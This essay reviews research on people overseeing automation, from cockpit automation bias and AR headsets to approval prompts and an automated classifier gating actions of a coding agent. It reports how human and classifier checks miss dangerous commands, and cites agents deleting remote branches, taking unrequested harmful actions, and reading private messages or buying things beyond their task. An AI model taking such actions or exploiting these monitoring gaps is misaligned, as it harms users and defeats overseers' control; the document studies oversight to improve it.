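Cues that are sometimes wrong seem to leave people more alert. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (Yeh and Wickens, 2001), 16 military personnel flew a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets, using cues that were right either always or 75 percent of the time. Yeh's dissertation under Wickens, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), reports that people detected more of the unexpected targets near a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable. This suggests that people with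 a very reliable display will look around less and so miss more of what it leaves out. Making cues less reliable is not a remedy, because it also makes them less useful.

Warden and colleagues summarise another experiment with soldiers, which compared a headset with a hand-held display, using cues that were right 85 percent of the time. The headset helped more when the cue was right and did more harm when the cue marked something that wasn't a target. Soldiers with the headset were also worse at detecting dangerous targets that had no cue. This is the most direct evidence that errors are harder to catch when a cue is in a person's line of sight than when it is shown elsewhere.

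Surgeons face a similar risk, because AR can guide them inside the body while something unexpected happens nearby. Dixon, Daly and colleagues (2013), in *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, measured whether surgeons detected unexpected findings and found that the guidance could make surgeons miss them.

The effect doesn't appear in every experiment. In a later one, people watched a video of a robotic kidney operation with a wireframe overlay, a solid overlay or none, and some also had to count instrument movements. Counting significantly affected whether they noticed foreign objects in the video, but the overlays did not. Watching a video is easier than operating, so an overlay may matter more when the person is using it to operate.

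### Bumped heads on a simulated ship

For a factory worker, the unexpected object may be a low pipe. Camacho-Fidalgo, Judkins and colleagues (2025) built a copy of a cargo ship's steering gear room for *Analyzing the Impact of Augmented Reality Head-Mounted Displays on Workers' Safety*. The room had 14 hazards, including low doorways, raised door sills, pipes near the floor, printed oil spills and a black patch representing a hole. Sensors recorded each time someone hit or stepped on one. Recorded ship noise played throughout, and an alarm interrupted the work after three minutes.

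Sixty people carried out inspection tasks in this room while a researcher next door guided them by video call. They used one of three devices:

- the Trimble XR10, a HoloLens 2 mounted on a hard hat, which showed floating panels in front of the work;
- the RealWear Navigator 520, with a small screen below the right eye;
- a smartphone that left their hands free.

People wearing the XR10 knocked their heads and knees significantly more often than people using either of the other devices. They also had more trouble getting through the hatch doors and felt less safe. The researchers conclude that headsets need safety features before companies can confidently introduce them in dangerous places.

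The guidance was the same for everyone and came from a person, so wrong instructions can't explain the result. Attention capture might explain it, since the floating panels covered part of the view. But the XR10 has more hardware on the head than the Navigator, which could account for some of the head knocks, and its visor may hide a door sill near the wearer's feet. Camacho-Fidalgo's team cites earlier work in which AR displays did not significantly distract people, though that experiment used only tripping hazards in an open area. Separating the effects of the graphics and the hardware would require a study in which everyone wears the same headset, as in Tang's experiment, but only half see the panels.

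## Pilots and plant operators supervising automation

By the early 1980s, computers were doing much of the work in cockpits, chemical plants and power stations, and pilots and operators had to supervise them. Their job was close to overseeing an AI agent, whereas a worker in a headset still does the job by hand. However, the computers had much narrower tasks than an AI agent and followed fixed rules.

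### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why supervising automation is hard. A designer who considers people unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and has to monitor the machine and take over when it can't handle a situation.

Taking over from automation requires skill, and physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator can change the output of a process smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Someone who used to run the plant by hand but now only watches it may be inexperienced again. She also has to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

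The operator also needs to understand the plant. People learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they forget what they don't use. Bainbridge feared that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need time to get a feel for what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

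Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can alert operators to a problem, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

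A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, and then asks a person to check those decisions. She can't follow the computer's reasoning as it happens, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Someone who reviews an agent's code after a run has a better chance, because she has more time and can run tests.

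Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She wanted automation to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. If people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. She also thought the most reliable systems might need the most operator training, since their operators get the least practice.

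Bainbridge also had doubts about computers that give people instructions. An operator who only carries out instructions gets no practice in thinking, and a machine could probably carry them out more reliably. She wondered, too, how much people would learn from a display so clear that they didn't have to think about it. She drew on Craik's research on memory, as Wuttke and colleagues did almost forty years later in the factory trial.

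### Errors with an aid that was usually right

Bainbridge's paper is an argument and reports no experiment of her own. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested part of her argument in *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* by comparing people who did the same job with and without a computer aid. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, gives the details.

Eighty students used a simple flight simulator for eight sessions of just over eight minutes each. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, they had to press the correct button. There were 100 such events, including those in which the aid was wrong.

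Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It was right in 88 events. In six it stayed silent, and in another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers had told these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the other instruments were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
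|---|---|---|
| Correct responses when the aid was right (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed when the aid was silent (6 events) | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed (6 events) | 3.9 | not applicable |
| Correct responses overall (100 events) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

An omission error is missing an event because the aid is silent, and a commission error is following a wrong instruction from the aid. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none.

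Even so, the aid improved the overall score. If people had behaved the same way at other error rates, it would have remained useful until it failed in about one event in five. Like the calculation for the arrows in the visual search experiments, this one treats all errors as equally serious.

On average, the students estimated that the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, below the true figure of 94 percent for both its announcements and its instructions, so a belief that it was perfect doesn't explain their errors. Those who said it let them hand over responsibility made more errors, particularly commission errors (a correlation of 0.66). But the students also had a joystick task that never stopped, and a gauge stayed in the red zone for only ten seconds, so they had less opportunity to check than a reviewer with an afternoon to read an agent's code.

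Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Almost all the pilots still shut down the engine, though they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

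### Informing, advising, deciding and acting

The word "automation" covers both an alarm and an autopilot. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed dividing automation into four stages according to which part of a person's work the machine does. The table applies these stages to a hospital, a headset for assembly work and a coding agent.

| Stage | Hospital system | Assembly headset | Coding agent |
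|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Points out abnormal symptoms | Detects the parts on the table | Reads the program |
| Analysing it | Suggests a diagnosis | Works out whether a part is in position | Looks for the cause of a bug |
| Choosing an action | Recommends a treatment | Shows which part goes where | Decides which lines to change |
| Carrying it out | Runs an infusion pump | None, since the worker does it | Edits the files |

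Each stage can also be automated to a higher or lower level. At the stage of choosing an action, a machine may offer several options, pick one that a person can veto, or decide alone. Advice and decisions therefore belong to the same stage and differ in how much say the person keeps. The degree of automation is higher at later stages and at higher levels within a stage.

Headset instructions automate the choice of action, even though an engineer usually made that choice in advance. A box that highlights a loose connector for an inspector only provides information. A coding agent can work at all four stages, and a permission prompt gives one decision back to the overseer just before the last stage.

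Whether automation only analyses information or also chooses the action seems to matter most, because a person who no longer has to choose can accept the automation's choice without thinking about the situation. Headset instructions and agents both choose the action, which makes them riskier, but a worker in a headset handles the parts and may notice when one doesn't fit.

### Taking over after a failure

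People often do badly when they suddenly have to take over a task from a machine, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. People kept different amounts of control, and the expert system later failed.

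After the failure, people who had been less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions. Situation awareness means knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People lost less awareness when they kept more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was that people had gone from actively working on the problem to passively taking in the system's answers. Pietschmann and colleagues explained the Lego car mistakes in a similar way, but Endsley and Kiris also measured people's awareness.

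Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments of this kind in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and checked whether the results followed the same order. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if the results always rise with more automation, -1 if they always fall, and 0 if they show no consistent direction.

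With more automation, people performed better while it worked (an average of 0.51 across 16 studies) and worse when it failed and they had to take over manually (-0.34 across nine). Their situation awareness also fell (-0.29 across 11). Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the farther they fall. They found no middle degree of automation that had the benefits without the drawbacks.

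The trade-off looked far stronger in six studies that compared systems on either side of the boundary between analysing information and choosing an action, where the average for performance after a breakdown was -0.90. However, according to the paper's table of results, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from members of the same team. The boundary is a plausible place to expect trouble, but two experiments are weak evidence for it.

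The other averages need care too. Onnasch and colleagues used the order of the results and whether differences were statistically significant, not the size of the differences, so -0.34 doesn't show how much worse people became. The result for awareness only just reached significance (p = 0.049) in a one-sided test for a fall. It also combines studies with conflicting results. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), awareness tended to rise with more automation.

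More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use experimental data to predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system, because complex systems behave in ways that simple ones don't. The sample gives their doubts some support, since only three of the 18 experiments used experts in realistic simulations and most of the others used students.

In the breakdown tests, the automation stopped and people had to carry on without it, whereas an agent that makes a mistake usually keeps working and hands over something that looks finished. The results on awareness are therefore more relevant to an overseer than those on taking over after a breakdown, partly because Onnasch and colleagues counted following wrong advice as a sign of lost awareness.

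### Training, accountability and a second person

People can learn to make fewer of these errors. In a second experiment in her NASA report, Skitka used the same simulator with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. All used the imperfect aid and had six chances to make each kind of error. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and another learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

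The third group followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions, compared with 64 percent in the first and 55 percent in the second. Explaining the problem therefore helped more than ordering people to check. But the third group still followed more than two wrong instructions out of six, and the training made no significant difference to omission errors. People given a doubtful instruction know where to look, but noticing that an aid has failed to report something requires constant watching.

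Two other measures had no significant effect on either kind of error: adding the word "Verify" to every instruction and having a second student help watch the instruments. The second student had to solve 75 multiplication problems at the same time, so the experiment is weak evidence about a reviewer whose only job is to check. Still, it suggests that a company can't assume two people will catch twice as many errors as one.

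Accountability is a less certain remedy. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots in simulated flights and found that making some of them more accountable for their performance did not significantly change how well they did. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so the finding doesn't show that a company could get the same result by making overseers answer for mistakes.

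### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, turns some of these concerns into legal duties. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The system has to enable its overseers, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
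- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

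Skitka's results suggest that awareness of automation bias is useful but won't be enough, particularly for problems the system doesn't report. The value of a stop button depends on what happens after someone presses it. Stopping a coding agent usually does little harm, but Bainbridge pointed out that operators can't simply shut down some processes, such as an aircraft in flight, so someone has to take over with whatever skill and awareness of the situation they still have.

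Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This is a stronger safeguard than having two people share one screen, as Skitka's pairs did. The article sets no minimum catch rate for any overseers, so a provider can't prove that oversight is effective by meeting a legal threshold.

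Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The Act lists uses such as screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, and also covers AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. An ordinary coding agent is not on the list, but an agent that ranks job applicants would normally be.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley (2026) reports that the law came into force on 27 July. According to Leaseurope (2026), the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products.

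## Headsets that show what a robot is about to do

Someone who works next to a robot can see it, but its body gives few hints about when, where and how it will move. Szafir (2019), in *Mediating Human-Robot Interactions with Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality*, calls this the motion inference problem. A headset can help by drawing the planned movement in the space where it will happen. Because the wearer is overseeing a machine that acts, experiments with these displays are the closest that headset research comes to the oversight of an AI agent.

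### From motion plan to picture

Before a robot arm moves, planning software usually works out the whole movement as a list of joint angles with times. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) sent this list to a HoloLens, which drew a row of blue copies of the arm along its future path. *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2019) describes a fuller system. To line up the graphics, the wearer first drags a life-size virtual robot until it covers the real one. She then sets a goal for the arm, looks at the path, and either says "move" to have the arm carry it out or asks for another path.

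The team had to decide how much of the movement to draw. In early tests, people had to watch an animated arm several times to take in the whole movement. A line tracing only the hand would be simpler, but it wouldn't show that the robot's elbow was about to hit something.

### Will the arm hit the blocks?

Rosen and colleagues tested the display on 32 people, who judged whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. Each person judged the same 14 movements in three ways: with the headset, with a similar picture on a computer screen, and with no picture. Without a picture, they watched the arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision. Half of the movements ended in a collision, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

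| Display | Correct judgements | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Seconds per movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | 76% | 1.79 | 12.0 |
| Screen | 66% | 0.94 | 19.4 |
| None | 60% | 0.79 | not comparable |

Sensitivity measures how well people tell the two kinds of movement apart, whether or not they tend to press the button when in doubt. The formula is

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations of a normal curve. Someone who guesses scores 0.

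The headset was significantly better than the screen on all three measures. The 2017 paper reports a time saving of 62 percent, but that figure is roughly the headset's time as a share of the screen's. The 2019 version corrects the saving to 38 percent.

People using the screen were not significantly more accurate than people with no picture, so drawing the plan wasn't enough by itself. A better screen might have narrowed the gap with the headset, because people at the screen saw the blocks only as a cloud of points from a depth camera, and many found it awkward to change their viewpoint with a mouse and keyboard. People with the headset saw the real blocks and could walk around them.

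Even with the headset, people misjudged about one movement in four. Collisions were far more common in the experiment than they would be with a robot in use. If only 10 movements in 1,000 led to a collision, and people judged colliding and safe movements equally well, at 76 percent, they would catch about 8 of the 10 collisions. They would also stop about 238 of the 990 safe movements, so 97 percent of their stops would be unnecessary. The experiment did not penalize missed collisions or unnecessary stops.

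### Working beside a drone

*Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* (Walker, Hedayati and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people had their own work to do, whereas those in Rosen's experiment only had to judge the robot. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *Augmented reality enhances robot collaboration* (2018), participants strung coloured beads at six stations for eight minutes while a drone flew around the room. They had to stop and move away whenever it approached their station.

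Wei (2019), in *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, a seminar presentation on the experiment, gives the design. The 60 participants all wore a HoloLens. One group saw no graphics, and each of the others saw one of these:

- lines and spheres marking the drone's route and stops, with timers for its arrival and departure;
- an arrow that flew ahead along the route and left a line behind it;
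- a large eyeball drawn over the drone, which looked towards the next stop;
- a radar-like display of where the drone was relative to the wearer.

The first three made people significantly more efficient than no graphics did, and the route with timers made the drone's intentions clearest. Wei reports no efficiency gain for the radar, which showed the drone's position but not its destination.

In VRROOM's interview *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers*, Szafir says a headset has an advantage over a tablet because a person with a tablet has to look back and forth between the robot and the map, and work out where a point on the map is in the room. His laboratory had found that shifting attention like this made people crash a drone more often when they were flying it themselves. He also describes a design that the team dropped, which put virtual walls around the drone's future path to keep people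 out. The walls cluttered the view and confused people.

The bead experiment is weaker evidence about oversight than Rosen's because nobody had to judge whether the drone's plan was good. People used the plan to organise their own work. Knowing that an agent will finish in ten minutes can also help someone plan her time, but it won't help her find a fault in what the agent produces.

### A robot that often fails

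In both experiments, the robot followed a fixed plan. Newer robots often run on a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images into movements and may act unsuitably in situations its training did not cover. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, used a headset to supervise such robots. Some were very unreliable. One learned from ten demonstrations to put a pot on a stove, place a carrot in it and close the lid, and it succeeded in 4 percent of its attempts.

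The operator wears a Meta Quest 3 headset, which shows the robot's predicted movement for the next 1.5 seconds as two coloured trails, one for each tip of its gripper. The preview updates every half second. If the trails look wrong, for example because they head for the pot before the gripper has picked up the carrot, the operator holds a trigger on the controller and steers the robot by hand. The headset keeps showing what the robot's policy would do from the current position, and the operator lets go of the trigger once the predicted movement looks right. The robot then learns from the corrections.

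Robots trained this way succeeded in 70.3 percent of attempts on average, compared with 44.0 percent for robots trained with an existing method. But the two methods differ in more than the headset. With the existing method, the operator stepped in without a preview, and the robot learned only to imitate the corrections. The new method also taught it to avoid the movements the operator rejected.

Jiang and colleagues separated the effects of the two changes in a further test on four tasks. When robots only imitated the corrections, the preview raised average success from 37 to 40 percent. When they also learned from rejected movements, it raised success from 31 to 54 percent. The preview therefore seems to have helped mainly by recording what the robot would have done wrong. The results were also erratic, because average success fell to 12 percent when the team used the new method to train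 robots on a mixture of corrections made with and without the preview, lower than with either kind alone.

These figures measure how well the robot did after retraining, not what share of errors the operator caught or how often she took over unnecessarily. The study shows that a person can use a preview to step in before an error, but not how reliably people do so.

### Where the robot is and where it will go

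A preview might also take attention away from everything else. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, had 30 people follow a robot dog through a cluttered room in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. Half wore AR glasses that showed the next 4.5 metres of the robot's route on the floor, and the other half had the same information on a phone map. The researchers stopped the task three times, blanked out the view and asked about the robot and the surroundings.

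The glasses helped people know where the robot was. At the first stop, 13 of 15 people with glasses could say where it was relative to them, compared with 7 of 15 with phones. But people with glasses were no better at predicting what the robot would do next or noticing hazards, such as a remote-controlled car crossing their path. Eye tracking suggests this was because the glasses freed people from looking at the map, but much of that attention went to the graphics drawn in the room. With 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

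NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* reports a more favourable result for a phone app that overlays a robot's destination, route and safety zone on the camera view. The 58 participants correctly answered 86.5 percent of questions about the robot and its surroundings. The article says the app made people significantly better at anticipating the robot, but it gives no score for people without the app, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

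### Walking across the red squares

Some headsets show people where they may walk but not the robot's plan behind those limits. Chang, Luebbers and colleagues, in *Human Non-Compliance with Robot Spatial Ownership Communicated via Augmented Reality*, tested this kind of display in a mock warehouse. Twenty people fetched parts from bins while a drone took inventory. A HoloLens coloured the floor blue where people could walk, red where the robot had priority and yellow where neither had priority. Partway through, the blue path back to the workbench disappeared for 60 seconds.

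Five of the 20 participants walked back across the forbidden squares. One thought the system had a glitch, and another said he could see that it was safe. Nobody had told them why any square was forbidden, so they relied on the drone's current position, but the colours showed where it might go next. A drawn flight path might have given them a reason to wait, though the experiment did not test one.

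All 20 said they had felt safe. Those who thought the robot was more intelligent looked at it less often while they were on the floor. If the same is true of AI agents, overseers will check them less as they seem more capable, even if the remaining errors matter just as much.

### The same display for an AI agent

Rosen's experiment is the best evidence that showing a plan helps a person judge it, but the picture had several advantages in that task. The first is that a novice can see the drawn arm pass through a block without knowing what the arm is for. An overseer judging a change to a computer program has to read the new lines and work out what the program will do. Only a few of an agent's mistakes are visible at a glance, such as the wrong person in the address line of an email or the wrong folder in a list of files to delete.

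Even with robots, the path alone doesn't reveal every mistake. In the *Mirror Eyes* (2025) experiment, people monitored a robot that could pick up the wrong object or put the right object on the wrong plate. Either movement may be smooth and hit nothing, so a person can recognise the mistake only by comparing the movement with the request. Overseers of agents usually have to make the same kind of comparison, and their requests tend to be much less precise than an instruction to put one object on one plate.

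The displays also showed only a little at a time. People needed about 12 seconds to judge one arm movement. At that pace, checking 200 of an agent's actions would take 40 minutes, and many edits take longer to judge. Showing less at a time makes each check quicker but hides mistakes that develop slowly. A 1.5-second preview is enough to see a gripper miss a carrot, but checking an agent's first edit may not reveal a poor design choice that causes no trouble until the twentieth.

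A preview is useful only if the machine then does what the preview showed. Agents can be better than robots at this, at least for single actions. Software can display the exact text of an edit or an email and then save or send it unchanged, whereas Rosen's graphics drifted by several centimetres over a long session. A plan in words is much less precise. An agent that proposes to update the login page and run the tests has left most of the details open, and it may change the plan when a test fails. Jiang's robots had a milder form of this problem, since they normally carried out only the first half second of each preview before a new prediction replaced the rest.

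None of these experiments tested whether people would notice a robot deliberately departing from the plan they had been shown. The visual search experiments give reason to doubt that they would, because people shown an arrow pointing to the wrong object usually chose that object.

Finally, people with the headset could see the blocks directly. A planner can only avoid obstacles that it has data on. If a block is missing from its map, it may plan a path through the block. The wearer will then see the drawn arm pass through a real object, a problem that the robot's own map would not show. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) adds that displays of a robot's plans and perceptions don't directly help people understand the limits of its field of view, so the wearer may not know when to look for such gaps.

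An overseer has this kind of independent view of some of an agent's actions. If an agent drafts an email offering a customer a refund, she may already know the customer and the amount, and can spot a wrong figure herself. If the agent edits a program she doesn't know well, she can open the files, but she can't see directly from them what the program will do when it runs. A clearer display of the edit would save her some searching, but she would still need a test or other evidence to find out whether the edit was right.

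## Approving an agent's actions while it works

A permission prompt shows the overseer the exact action the agent proposes to take next, but it may reveal little about the result. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 incident reports. Problems with the user's review of the agent's actions played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent acted without an approval prompt, which some users allow because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. A few reports involved both problems.

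### Approval fatigue

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop reading them. The approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the commands the agent asks to run are probably harmless.

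Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off.

Developers also report this fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about approval requests. Nearly half said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds, and another stopped caring once the requests began to look alike.

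Most respondents said they paid more attention when a request would write or delete something or raise the agent's privileges (77 percent), or when they didn't expect the request (64 percent). If they do, they should notice a dangerous command among routine ones. Anthropic tested this, and compared people with the automated check it wanted to use in their place.

### How automatic approval works

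In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, decides whether an action may go ahead (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). The agent can read files and edit those in the project without a check. Most other actions go to the classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to a wrong decision.

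The check has two stages. In the first, the model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and blocks anything doubtful. In the second, which is slower, it reasons step by step to reconsider only the actions it blocked. Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The first stage alone blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 percent. The full check missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions.

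In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Requests can be ambiguous about this. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

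When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode became the default on most paid plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

### One dangerous command per tester

For its comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run that command, since only the text had changed.

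The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6 percent, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed 6 that testers rejected. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
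| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the tester and the classifier approved it, they would stop 943 commands, or 89.6 percent: 137 that both rejected, 800 that only the classifier rejected, and 6 that only the tester rejected. The total would be 937 with the classifier alone and 143 with the tester alone.

The person adds so little partly because testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They caught 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that got past it, not 6. Their overall catch rate therefore overstates how much they add as a second check.

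Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. The drop looks like fatigue, which is plausible given the decline in attention that Bainbridge described in people monitoring machines, but the testers who got through that many prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

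### How much the comparison proves

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to justify a change to it, so an independent replication would be valuable. The testers were paid to work on a stranger's code and had nothing to lose, so they may have read prompts less carefully than a developer whose own database is at risk. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, so the bias could go in either direction.

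Each tester was given only one planted command, so the study can't show whether a few testers would have caught nearly every dangerous command or all of them would have caught one occasionally. The difference matters to a company that can choose its overseers. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the classifier's 89 percent reflects only how it classified those few.

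The most important missing figure is the testers' false alarm rate, the share of harmless commands they rejected. If it was 13.6 percent, the same as the share of harmful commands they rejected, they couldn't tell the two kinds apart. If it was 3 percent, as it is for users in practice, their sensitivity (*d′*) would be about 0.8, roughly that of the people in Rosen's robot experiment who had no picture of the arm's path. The classifier's false alarm rate on these commands is also unknown, and the 0.4 percent figure can't replace it because it comes from a different set of actions and an earlier version.

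Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and users had chosen which mode to work in. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode, that mode's percentage would be lower even if it were no safer.

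These weaknesses still don't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6 and 89 percent. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but pointed out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still get through. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed some actions that went too far.

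Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That makes sense for someone who gets a few such requests and reads them, but the study gives no reason to expect effective review from someone who has already clicked through 50 others.

### Eighteen prompts in plain language

People catch far more when the prompts are few and easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the user's requests and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in ordinary words.

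The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching actions and 5.9 percent of the necessary ones (the false alarm rate), which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. Overreaching actions were much more common than in real use, at seven in 18, which gave people more reason to look for them.

Some of the actions they allowed may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven allowed it to announce the user's trip publicly. Nobody had asked for either action, but many people would welcome the phone call. Whether to allow the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study depends less on personal preference, so the two catch rates measure somewhat different things.

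For a second group of 44 people, a model approved eight harmless actions itself and left ten for them to decide, including all seven that went too far. They blocked 53.9 percent of the actions that went too far, slightly less than the people who had to answer all 18 prompts. Cutting the number of prompts didn't make people stricter in a session of this length, perhaps because 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone.

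The third group, of 35 people, set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. In 114 of 140 cases they chose "ask", which postponed the decision until the prompt appeared. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent in the group that reviewed every action. Yan can't explain the difference. All three groups felt about equally in control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much overreach an overseer is stopping.

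### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of these plans, but only 3 percent of prompts to approve a single action. The difference shows that the same users don't approve everything by reflex. It doesn't show whether they catch more errors when reviewing plans, because nobody knows how many of the plans or commands were faulty.

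Several things could explain why users reject plans more often than commands. Users ask for a plan to discuss it, so a rejection may only mean that they want the agent to add a test or do the work in another order. They also review a plan once, before the agent starts the work, while they review commands dozens of times and each rejection interrupts work in progress. People who ask for plans may also be more careful or have harder tasks.

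Plans are also easier to judge than individual commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what approval prompts show and finds that plans and exact file changes give the reviewer the most information. Most prompts in products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the least. A developer can compare a plan with what she wanted, but to judge a command she has to work out what it does and why the agent needs it now.

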